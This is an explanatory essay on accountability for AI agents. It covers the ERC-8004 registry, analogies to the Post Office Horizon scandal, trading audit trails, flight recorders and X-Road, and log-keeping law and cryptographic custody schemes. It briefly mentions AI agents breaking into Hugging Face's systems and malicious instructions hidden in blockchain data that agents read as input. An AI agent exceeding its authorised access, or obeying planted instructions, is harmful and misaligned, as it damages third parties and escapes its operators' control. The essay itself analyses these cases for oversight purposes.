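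ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is meant for agents whose operators don't know each other. Its contracts went live in January 2026. It provides one registry for identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of agents' work. Under Ethereum's specification, each agent in the identity registry is a unique numbered token. BuildBear's *ERC-8004* explains that the token's owner controls the agent and can transfer it to someone else. Each token has an attached file that lists the agent's abilities and contact details, according to CryptoSlate.

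| Part of the entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number, registry and blockchain | This entry is different from every other | Whether one person is behind a thousand entries |
| Owner's blockchain address | Someone with the right key controls the entry | That person's name and country |
| File of abilities and contact details | What the owner chose to publish | Whether it is true; proof of control over a web address is optional |
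| Payment address | An attacker can't change it without a valid signature | Who receives the money |

According to Ethereum's text, the registry for independent checks defines only an interface through which others can record their results. The registry doesn't carry out checks itself, and the standard doesn't cover payments.

Suppose the unpaid order for 2,000 boards came from an agent registered this way. The supplier could see which address controlled the entry on the day of the order and whether the token had changed hands since, but the address alone wouldn't identify anyone to summon to court. If the owner had proved control of a website, the supplier could ask the company that registered the site's name who the customer was. Removing the entry wouldn't stop the agent, because its software runs somewhere else. It would only make the agent harder to find, and services that require an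 entry might refuse it.

In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on Ethereum's developer forum, one developer objects that the standard is basically a registry of service endpoints, the network addresses where programs can be reached, and that its full title, "Trustless Agents", promises too much. "A registry of service endpoints" seems a fair description of the identity registry, since the supplier can use it to find out where to send a message but not who is responsible for the reply.

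### The case for agents without owners

Supporters see the missing owner as an advantage. A company that runs the only registry can delete an agent's account and reputation, but an entry on a public ledger doesn't depend on that company. BuildBear, which makes tools for blockchain developers, calls the identifier "censorship-resistant". *ERC 8004*, a code repository for the standard, argues that agents can own their identity and take their reputation with them, whereas an Uber driver's ratings stay with Uber. According to Monad, another blockchain project, a portable identity and a verifiable record let agents act as "accountable economic actors".

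Chan and colleagues' warning about certified operators gives the argument some support. If a few companies decided which agents could use banks and shops, an open registry would give everyone else a way in. Ownerless agents could also put up a deposit to compensate wronged customers without a court case.

However, a deposit covers losses only up to its own amount. If the timber trader had locked up €10,000, a supplier owed €46,400 would still lose €36,400. If five suppliers with equal claims came forward at once, each would get €2,000. If the trader were a company, the supplier could sue it for the rest, but an ownerless agent has no other assets to claim. Losing the deposit would count as a consequence in Bovens's terms, but there would be no actor to explain what went wrong.

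Reputation is a weak substitute for a known owner if new identities are easy to create. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents, and could establish only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. Someone with 88 agents could have 87 of them praise the other one, and could abandon any agent that got a bad reputation. Reid and colleagues would prevent this by tying every agent to a verified person. That would work, but reputation would then depend on each agent having an owner.

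The permanence that protects an agent from censorship also makes a harmful record hard to remove. An early user of the standard warns in a second *ERC-8004* forum thread about malicious instructions hidden in ledger data. Agents read this data as part of their input, so one such record could affect every agent that reads it for as long as the blockchain exists. A company could delete the same record from its own database in minutes.

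Agents can also lose their owners by accident. If the furniture maker went bankrupt, its purchasing agent might keep running on a server paid for until the end of the year. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits so that abandoned agents shut down automatically. They point out that legal accountability normally depends on a person or organisation with obligations, and they leave it to lawyers and legislators to decide whether an agent could itself be a legal person. Legal personhood would let the supplier sue the timber trader, but it wouldn't increase the deposit.

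Even when an agent has no owner, there is usually someone who wrote its program, someone who owns the machines that run its model, and perhaps someone who takes the profits. A court might hold one of them responsible, though each would have the kind of excuse described in the problem of many hands. The supplier can avoid having to find a responsible person by asking for payment in advance or by selling only to customers who have signed a contract. People who never chose to deal with the agent can't protect themselves this way, as was the case for Hugging Face when agents broke into its systems.

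## What happened in other fields that kept records in one place or in many?

Nobody has yet run similar AI agents under central and distributed custody for long enough to compare the results. Post offices, stock markets, airlines and the Estonian state have been deciding for much longer who keeps the record of what a person or machine did.

| System | Who records | Who holds the records | Who can inspect them |
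|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, the accounting system of British post offices | Software that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office | Fujitsu, with partial copies at the Post Office | Fujitsu; the Post Office on request; branch managers for a few weeks and only in part |
| Consolidated Audit Trail, for US securities trading | Brokers and exchanges | One central repository, besides the firms' own books | Regulators |
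| Flight recorders | Devices on the aircraft | The airline, then investigators after an accident | Investigators; courts under conditions |
| X-Road, for data exchange in Estonia | Both institutions in each exchange | Each institution | The institutions, their supervisors and, in part, citizens |

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 2000. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to answer for any shortfall it showed in their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales between 2000 and autumn 2013 using Horizon data as proof that money was missing. Many of these losses had never happened. BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction.

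*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) ruled on a claim by sub-postmasters. It described an audit store that recorded everything done in a branch, down to the keystrokes, in a form that could be written only once but read many times. Fujitsu held the store, and the Post Office had to request extracts, paying hundreds of pounds for each one beyond a yearly allowance. The Post Office instead used its own management data to decide how to handle discrepancies, although the audit store was a much better record. The management data did not capture every keystroke, and its timestamps were an hour apart from Fujitsu's.

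In October 2012, who seemed to be at fault depended on which record was checked. The management data showed the sub-postmaster at Lepton cancelling a customer's payment of a £76.09 phone bill. He paid the Post Office the money but denied cancelling the payment, and he brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, which showed that the sub-postmaster was right.

Few sub-postmasters could get that far. They could see their own transactions for 42 days, later 60, and print them on very long till rolls. Branches balanced their accounts every four or five weeks. Under the 42-day limit, someone who found a shortfall at the end of a five-week period had a week before the oldest entries disappeared. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

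Even the full record might not have cleared everyone. Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of this access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it recorded only when someone logged on or off. Staff used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. Fraser also noted gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store.

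The lawsuit gave the sub-postmasters' side access to Fujitsu's internal fault records, and their expert and his team examined about 7,500 of them. In one, from 2006, an employee had written that a problem "has been around for years". The Post Office's own expert eventually accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". But Fujitsu still controlled the supply of evidence, and it produced another 5,000 fault records months after the trial had ended.

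The people with access to the records did not always want to examine them. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A colleague ordered an urgent review but called it off the same day.

Compensation has come faster than the inquiry's full findings or the police case files. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports payments of about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, the inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), said in July that he was still months from finishing the last five of six volumes. In late November, Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police had interviewed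 12 of the 15 suspects and hoped to have the case files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

At the furniture maker, the buyer is the person most like a sub-postmaster. If the company accused the buyer of typing 2,000, the company would hold the log and the buyer would have to disprove it. Horizon was ordinary software, so an expert could often trace a fault and reproduce it. The buyer is worse off in one respect, because an agent given the same instruction twice may act differently the second time, so rerunning it can't replace the original log.

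### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators had the power to demand trading records, but they had to piece them together from many firms and several audit trails. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and its counterpart for futures took nearly five months to produce their joint report. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator to build a single audit trail, and in 2016 it approved their plan.

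Brokers and exchanges now report orders, changes, cancellations and trades to one repository. The repository links these records, so a regulator can follow an order from the broker that received it to the exchange that executed it. The rules set the records' format and how closely the firms' clocks must agree, which deals with two of the problems an auditor of the timber order would face. The repository receives hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. Brokers still keep their own books, but according to an SEC fact sheet (2026), older shared systems such as the Order Audit Trail System have closed.

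The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost much more than planned. The law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* compares the SEC's 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with more than $248 million for 2025, and attributes the increase to growth in trading and message traffic. The industry also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding order, and InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that the SEC relaxed some requirements that September. Further changes in March 2026 included shorter data retention, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

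Critics also objected that the government could follow the trades of millions of people not suspected of anything, and that thieves would want the same data. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* describes an order of 13 January 2026 that lets the repository stop collecting and keeping names, addresses, years of birth, social security numbers and account numbers. Brokers still know who their customers are, so the compromise leaves the trading events in one place and the identities with thousands of firms.

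In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of the whole system and asked for comments on privacy, civil liberties, cost and cybersecurity. The review could lead to anything from small savings to a different design.

The compromise over personal data would be harder to copy in a similar archive for AI agents. A regulator can follow an order through the market without knowing the customer's name, but removing the buyer's instruction from an agent's log would remove the fact in dispute. Trading records also have a few standard fields, while an agent can send any message to anyone. And the SEC can take away a broker's licence for failing to report, but a carpenter who runs an agent in the workshop has no such licence.

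### Flight recorders

An airliner carries recorders for cockpit sound and for flight data such as speed and altitude. In normal operation, the airline holds them. Annex 13, a set of international rules from the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, requires the country where an accident happens to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody. The lead investigator gets "unrestricted control" over the recorders, the wreckage and the air traffic records. The investigator's authority must be independent of the aviation regulator. By contrast, METR's team at OpenAI could ask for records but not search for them, and OpenAI set the dates.

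The airline and the manufacturer can still contribute their expertise, but they don't get custody of the evidence. The countries where they are based may appoint representatives, who bring advisers from the companies. They can attend the reading of the recorders and receive the relevant documents, but they work under the lead investigator's control and can't publish findings without permission. The investigators must return the aircraft when they no longer need it.

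Since 26 November 2026 these rules have also covered many remotely piloted aircraft. The investigator's control now extends to the pilot's ground station, the data link and their recordings. This is closer to the situation of an AI agent, whose evidence may be split among an operator, a model provider and a service.

In return for this access, the rules limit how anyone can use the evidence. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to establish blame must be separate. The investigating country may not release cockpit audio, witness statements or investigators' opinions for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Slides from ICAO (2017) show that the protection covers the entire cockpit recording from the time of the accident and continues after the final report.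 ICAO reasons that people will stop speaking openly to investigators if their words can be used for other purposes.

The list of protected records omits raw flight data, although countries may add to the list. A rule for agents could similarly let courts see what an agent ordered and paid while giving more protection to private conversations in the same log.

The protection sometimes fails. After a Spanair crash in 2008, someone leaked the last cockpit audio to the Spanish media, and it ended up on the internet. The aviation lawyer Kenneth Quinn, quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation article, argued that judges will ignore international guidance unless a law requires them to follow it.

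Aviation can separate learning from blame partly because international law makes airlines compensate injured passengers up to a set amount without proof of fault. The timber supplier has no such guarantee. If a court couldn't use the agent's log, the supplier might lose the best evidence for its claim. The reason for keeping records secret is also weaker for agents, since an agent doesn't fear prosecution, though the engineers who run it might, and they could respond by recording less.

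Taking custody of a recording also doesn't help if it has already been overwritten. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, US investigators found that the cockpit recorder, which kept only the last two hours, had recorded over the sound of the event because nobody stopped it in time. An operator could lose an agent's log in the same way while people were still working out what had happened.

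### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia launched X-Road in 2001 so that public bodies could query one another's databases without copying everything into one place. If the police check a driving licence, for example, their server signs the request, and the licensing authority's server verifies the signature and signs the reply. In the standard set-up, both servers keep the signed messages, and a separate time-stamping service provides evidence of when they existed. The central operator distributes the list of members and the information needed to verify their signatures, but doesn't receive the content of the messages.

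If the police deleted their record of the query, the licensing authority would still have a copy with the police's signature. Neither record would show what an officer did with the answer. X-Road verifies only the institution, and the police's own software supplies the officer's name, so a false name would appear in both records.

Estonians can log in to a state portal and see which institutions have looked up their data, and when. The service covers only the databases that have joined it, and it may leave out queries such as those made in criminal investigations. Patients can also see who has opened their health records. Estonia's data protection authority has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up without a professional reason, in some cases after those people complained.

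However, the health records don't support a simple case for many keepers. Doctors and hospitals send them through X-Road to a national database, so one system holds both the records and the log of who opened them. A patient can catch a nurse snooping in this system as well as in a distributed one. The log helps because the person with the most reason to object can see it.

X-Road also has an easier task than a log of AI agents would. A patient can tell at a glance that a clinic they have never visited shouldn't have opened their file, but the supplier would need to read a long exchange to tell whether an agent had misunderstood the buyer. Every member of X-Road is also an organisation that someone has identified and admitted, while an agent on the open internet may belong to anyone.

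### Does access matter more than the number of keepers?

The cases suggest that a right to inspect the records, and a rule for transferring custody after an accident, may matter more than how many organisations keep them. Horizon is the best evidence for the right to inspect, because access changed while custody did not. Fujitsu held the audit store before and after the dispute at Lepton, and its fault records before and after the lawsuit, but the outcome changed when someone checked the records on behalf of the accused.

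The Post Office and Fujitsu also both kept Horizon records, but this did little to protect sub-postmasters. A second copy helps only if its keeper is willing to contradict the first, but both companies had reasons to defend the system, and the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults.

The flash crash counts against the claim. In 2010, regulators already had a right to inspect the records, but the records had so many keepers that reconstructing one afternoon of trading took months. Regulators needed someone to combine the records in advance. The number of keepers can therefore matter a great deal when a question involves hundreds of firms. It also matters for privacy, as the dispute over personal data in the repository shows.

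One weakness of custody rules is that they take effect only after a triggering event. A plane crash is an obvious trigger, but Horizon produced thousands of small shortfalls that each looked like one person's theft or mistake, so a rule written for accidents might never have applied. For AI agents, the trigger could be a formal dispute above a certain sum or a notice from a regulator.

The investigator also has to know whose records to take. An airliner can be traced to its operator through its registration number. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in until 20 July, so without an agent identifier, a right to seize the operator's log would have been useless before then.

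We can't tell from four well-known cases how often any of this holds, and people remember Horizon because it went so badly wrong. The cases do show what each right would have done for the timber supplier. A right to inspect would let its expert read the buyer's instruction. A custody rule would stop the furniture maker from altering the log once the dispute began. But the rule would come too late if the furniture maker had changed the figure before the supplier complained, unless someone else already held a copy or a fingerprint of the original.

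## What do record-keeping and privacy law demand of whoever holds the logs?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in certain products, so it would not cover the timber order. Suppose the furniture maker also uses an agent, bought from a software vendor, to sort job applications. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, and the furniture maker is the "deployer". The company that hosts the language model behind the agent may be neither.

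### A duty that follows custody

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The article lists the fields to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The hiring agent's vendor has to work out which events are relevant to risk, monitoring and supervision. A log with every applicant's score but no record of who changed the scoring instructions might still comply.

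Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the furniture maker to keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", a phrase that also appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*. This limit makes sense when the software runs on a customer's own computers and the vendor never sees the logs. But it also lets whoever chooses where the logs are stored determine who has to keep them.

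| Where the hiring agent's log is | Who must keep it for six months | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker's servers | The furniture maker | The vendor can't study faults without asking |
| The vendor's servers | The vendor | The furniture maker depends on the vendor to explain its own decisions |
| A storage company that follows the furniture maker's instructions | Probably the furniture maker, which can order deletion | Little, if the contract is clear |
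| Partly with the vendor, partly with the furniture maker | Each, for its own part | Nobody has to join the parts |
| An independent keeper that neither company can overrule | Perhaps nobody | The keeper is neither provider nor deployer |

In the bottom row, the independent keeper is hard for an interested party to influence, but the legal duty may be weakest. A regulator could argue that the log was always under the furniture maker's control, because the furniture maker chose the keeper and could have insisted on its own copy. No court has decided this, because the duty does not apply yet. The simplest fix is for the furniture maker to keep a full copy and send a second one to the independent keeper.

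Other articles partly fill this gap. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's amendments, the vendor's instructions must, where relevant, describe how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The vendor also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. An authority can demand logs from the vendor, but only those under the vendor's control. If the vendor goes bankrupt, member states must make sure that its technical documentation stays available to the authorities for ten years, but that rule does not mention logs.

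The Act is clearer about stopping the agent. The furniture maker must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and the system must let them interrupt it. If the company has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the operator wherever the logs are, but an operator that can't read them may not notice the risk.

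None of this binds the furniture maker before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors change agents often, so many agents would presumably lose the exemption quickly, though a vendor could argue that a new model version does not significantly change the design.

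The same regulation lets authorities fine companies that breach the rule on supplier agreements. It also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the article that contains the deployer's logging duty, and those guidelines would be a good place to define "control".

### When a defendant withholds the log

Europe's new product liability rules approach the problem from the other end, by making it costly to withhold evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and a correction in May moved it by a day.)

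The timber supplier could not use it, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, destroyed data or damage to property that is not used solely for work. Suppose instead that a householder's AI agent controls the heating. In January it switches the boiler off, a pipe freezes, and water ruins €20,000 worth of floors and furniture. The householder sues the app company that sold the agent.

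The case could then go through these steps:

1. The householder presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the burst pipe and a message from the agent about saving energy.
2. The court orders the app company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present a log in a form that people can understand.
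3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

The company can rebut both presumptions, but it would probably need the log to do so, which removes much of the benefit of withholding a damaging record. The presumptions are a milder version of the common-law rule Kolt found, which requires the better-informed party to prove that it disclosed enough.

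The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" weakens the disclosure rule. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days, before anyone complained, has arguably not withheld anything. The same is arguably true of a company whose logs belong to an independent keeper, because the rule applies to the parties in the case. The householder would then need a different presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity. That presumption requires them to show that a defect was likely, which is harder without a log.

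An injured person could also sue in time and find that every company had lawfully deleted its records. The person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but in most cases must do so within ten years of the product going on sale. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and only for high-risk systems, which may not include the heating agent.

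If the householder held the agent's log, as in designs that give users custody, the app company could also ask the court to order the householder to disclose it. People who keep their own logs should expect those logs to be used against them, for example if a log shows that they told the agent to switch the boiler off.

### Paying first and arguing about shares later

Suppose the app company blames the model provider, and both blame the thermostat maker. The court finds all three products defective and would assign 50% of the blame to the app company, 30% to the thermostat maker and 20% to the model provider. The app company has gone bankrupt, so if each company owed only its own share, the householder would receive €10,000.

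The directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. The householder can collect €20,000 from the thermostat maker, which may then recover €4,000 from the model provider. What happens to the app company's €10,000 depends on national law, but it doesn't affect what the householder receives. A company can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party's mistake, or use its terms of service to escape liability to the injured person.

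This is a good answer to the problem of many hands. It leaves the question of who did what to a later dispute between companies, which have more records and money than the householder. But it covers only those who are liable in the first place. The model provider pays only if its model was defective and made the whole product defective. The directive usually doesn't cover a business that only uses an agent, unless it substantially modifies the agent. Software that volunteers give away outside any commercial activity is also exempt, so there might be no manufacturer to sue over the carpenter's downloaded model.

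If a product has no identifiable maker or importer in the EU, its distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within one month. Nobody has a similar incentive to identify the ownerless timber trader.

### Who is responsible for personal data in a shared log?

The furniture maker's logs contain personal data, such as applicants' histories and the buyer's messages, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to them. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A storage company that follows the furniture maker's instructions is a processor. An auditor that decides for itself how long to keep its copy and who may read it is probably a controller.

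Companies that decide together why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers. They must agree which of them handles requests from the people concerned, but those people can exercise their rights against any of them. As in product liability, each controller or processor responsible for a harmful breach can have to pay the full compensation and then recover the others' shares.

Companies can be joint controllers for only part of a project. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German clothing shop, Fashion ID, that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By that reasoning, if the furniture maker, the supplier and the bank set up a common log, they would probably be joint controllers of the data they put there.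 If each company keeps its own records for its own purposes, it is responsible for those records. Splitting custody of the logs therefore doesn't have to weaken responsibility for privacy, but the companies need to write down in advance who does what.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

The copyright cases against OpenAI show that a central store of logs can give a court useful evidence but can also put users' privacy at risk. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT used their articles in its answers. The best evidence was people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had been deleting some of them.

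In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts or businesses on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan. Individual users asked to join the case to object, but the judge refused. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, after the parties reached an agreement, so most consumers had been unable to permanently delete their conversations for about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved.

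The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*). Conversations with no copied articles still mattered because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

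The court relied on three safeguards. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample, and a confidentiality order restricted who could read it. Anderson Kill, a law firm, adds that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. A conversation about someone's illness or divorce can identify them without a name, and the firm notes that outsiders could not tell how thoroughly OpenAI had removed the identifying details.

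A small sample protects each conversation better than it protects each person. If OpenAI drew 20 million conversations at random from 20 billion, each conversation had a 0.1% chance of being selected. A person with 500 of those 20 billion conversations had a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one selected.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In their motion, they also allege that OpenAI already had searchable stores of logs without identifying details, and that by misdescribing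 them it forced the court to settle for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The main copyright question was also still undecided on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

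These were mostly ordinary chats, not agent logs, but a court could make the same orders for agent logs. If the conversations had been on millions of users' own devices, the publishers could hardly have collected a fair sample. Storing them centrally made the evidence available, but it also exposed people who had nothing to do with the case. The court still had to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about what the company had stored and how it could search it.

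### American law mostly begins with the dispute

No general federal statute in the United States appears to require operators to keep agent logs. The duty usually comes from the rules of civil procedure, under which a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell a jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The European presumption of a defect does not require such intent.

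American courts also generally treat a company as controlling any records it has a legal right to obtain, so the furniture maker couldn't avoid handing over a log by storing it with a contractor. If an independent organisation held the log, the supplier could seek a subpoena against that organisation. Splitting custody therefore leaves a smaller gap in American litigation than it might under the AI Act, as long as the log still exists.

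Some industries have stricter rules. An outside firm that keeps a securities broker's required records must generally promise the SEC in writing to hand them over on request, and the broker remains responsible for the records. A similar promise from independent keepers of agent logs would fill the bottom row of the AI Act table.

States have added pieces of their own, and California has three that bear on agents:

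- Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated hiring and promotion systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum.
- Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
- Also since January 2026, developers of the most capable models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

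The rule against blaming the AI removes one of the excuses Nissenbaum described, but companies can still dispute causation and blame each other. The incident rule gives the state a report written by the developer, but it doesn't give the state custody of the underlying logs.

### Erasing part of a log that nobody should be able to alter

Keeping logs longer helps investigators but harms privacy. The GDPR requires controllers to delete personal data they no longer need, and people can often demand its erasure. Exceptions cover data that a law requires a company to keep and data it needs for legal claims, so the buyer who typed 2,000 could not make the furniture maker erase that message during the dispute with the supplier. The AI Act's minimum retention period provides a similar exception for the first six months, which is why datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls it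 a "legal baseline" for retention. After that, the company needs another reason to keep the data.

Logs are harder to erase, and more likely to leak, when several organisations hold copies. If five organisations each independently have a 95% chance of finding and deleting all their copies, the chance that every copy is deleted is about 77%, and backups lower it further.

An append-only log makes erasure requests harder to honor, because deleting an entry looks the same as tampering. The usual solution is to keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in the log and store the text elsewhere. The company can then delete the text and still verify the log. If it also records who deleted the text and why, an auditor can tell an erasure request from a cover-up, or at least knows whom to ask about the deletion.

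But someone can sometimes recover short or predictable text from its fingerprint. Suppose the erased entry contained an employee's name and a number of boards. Someone who knew the format and had a list of 300 staff could try every name with every quantity up to 10,000. A laptop can hash those three million guesses within seconds, and the guess whose hash matched the fingerprint would reveal the entry. Whoever holds the log can make guessing infeasible by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the text.

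Even this doesn't fully end the conflict, because the log may still show that the hiring agent rejected someone at 09:41 on a certain day, which could be enough for a colleague to work out who it was. Europe's data protection authorities warned in draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 that a hash of personal data can itself be personal data, and that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to erase it. The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in September 2025, holding that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Under that test, a witness that stores only the root of a whole log probably holds no personal data, but the furniture maker does, because it knows its applicants.

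Erasure also destroys evidence, whatever the storage design. Once the text and the random number are gone, the log still proves that an entry existed and when, but not what it contained.

### Two keys out of three

Encryption allows copies to be kept in several places without letting every keeper read them. With threshold decryption, a set number of key-holders must cooperate to open a file. For example, the furniture maker, an auditor and the company's works council, which represents the staff, could each hold one share of a key, and any two of them together could open the hiring agent's log.

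The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to make such shares in 1979. It hides the key in a straight line. With tiny numbers, and arithmetic that wraps round at 11 as a clock wraps round at 12, let the key be 7 and choose a random slope of 5:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | 7 + 5 × 1 = 12 | 1 |
| Auditor | 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 | 6 |
| Works council | 7 + 5 × 3 = 22 | 0 |

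Two shares are enough to recover the key because two points determine a line. The furniture maker's and the auditor's shares differ by 5, which is the slope. Going back one step from the furniture maker's share gives the key: 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps round to 7 because the numbers run only from 0 to 10. A single share fits every possible key, each with a different slope, so its holder learns nothing about the key. Real keys have dozens of digits.

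If the two holders pooled their shares, both would learn the key and could open everything else encrypted with it. Threshold decryption avoids this. Suppose opening one file requires c⁷, where c is a number stored with the file and exponents also wrap round at 11. The furniture maker uses its share to send c¹, and the auditor uses its share to send c⁶. Squaring the first number and dividing by the second gives c²⁻⁶ = c⁻⁴, which equals c⁷. This opens the file without either of them learning the key.

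The furniture maker now can't read the stored log alone, and it can't stop the auditor and the works council from reading it together. That suits a dispute over hiring, where the company is under suspicion. As with joint approval of permissions, the protection depends on the holders being independent, because any two could open the log in secret. This arrangement doesn't stop anyone from deleting the encrypted file, so more than one holder has to store a copy. The furniture maker's software also handles the text before encrypting it, so the company could keep an unencrypted copy or encrypt a false entry.

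Requiring every holder to take part is risky. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its own leadership election because it needed key shares from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs. The association reran the election with a rule that required only two of the three shares.

Elections are one of the technique's established uses. No operator appears to have announced using it for agent logs.

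### Someone to decide for the users

Threshold decryption enforces a decision about access, but someone still has to make that decision. Chan and colleagues raised the idea of a data trust for agent logs, in which trustees manage data or the rights over it for a group of people and have a legal duty to act in those people's interests. Few individuals could judge access requests one at a time, but trustees for users of personal assistants might let a researcher count failed payments, refuse an advertiser, and give an injured user's lawyer that user's own log.

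Data trusts have little track record, even with data simpler than agent logs. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for data from sensors in a new waterfront district, and critics objected that the company was designing the body meant to restrain it. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in 2020. The EU's Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023 and sets rules for companies that act as go-betweens for data, including a ban on using the data for their own purposes. Such a ban would suit a trust for agent logs, but there seems to be no public example of one.

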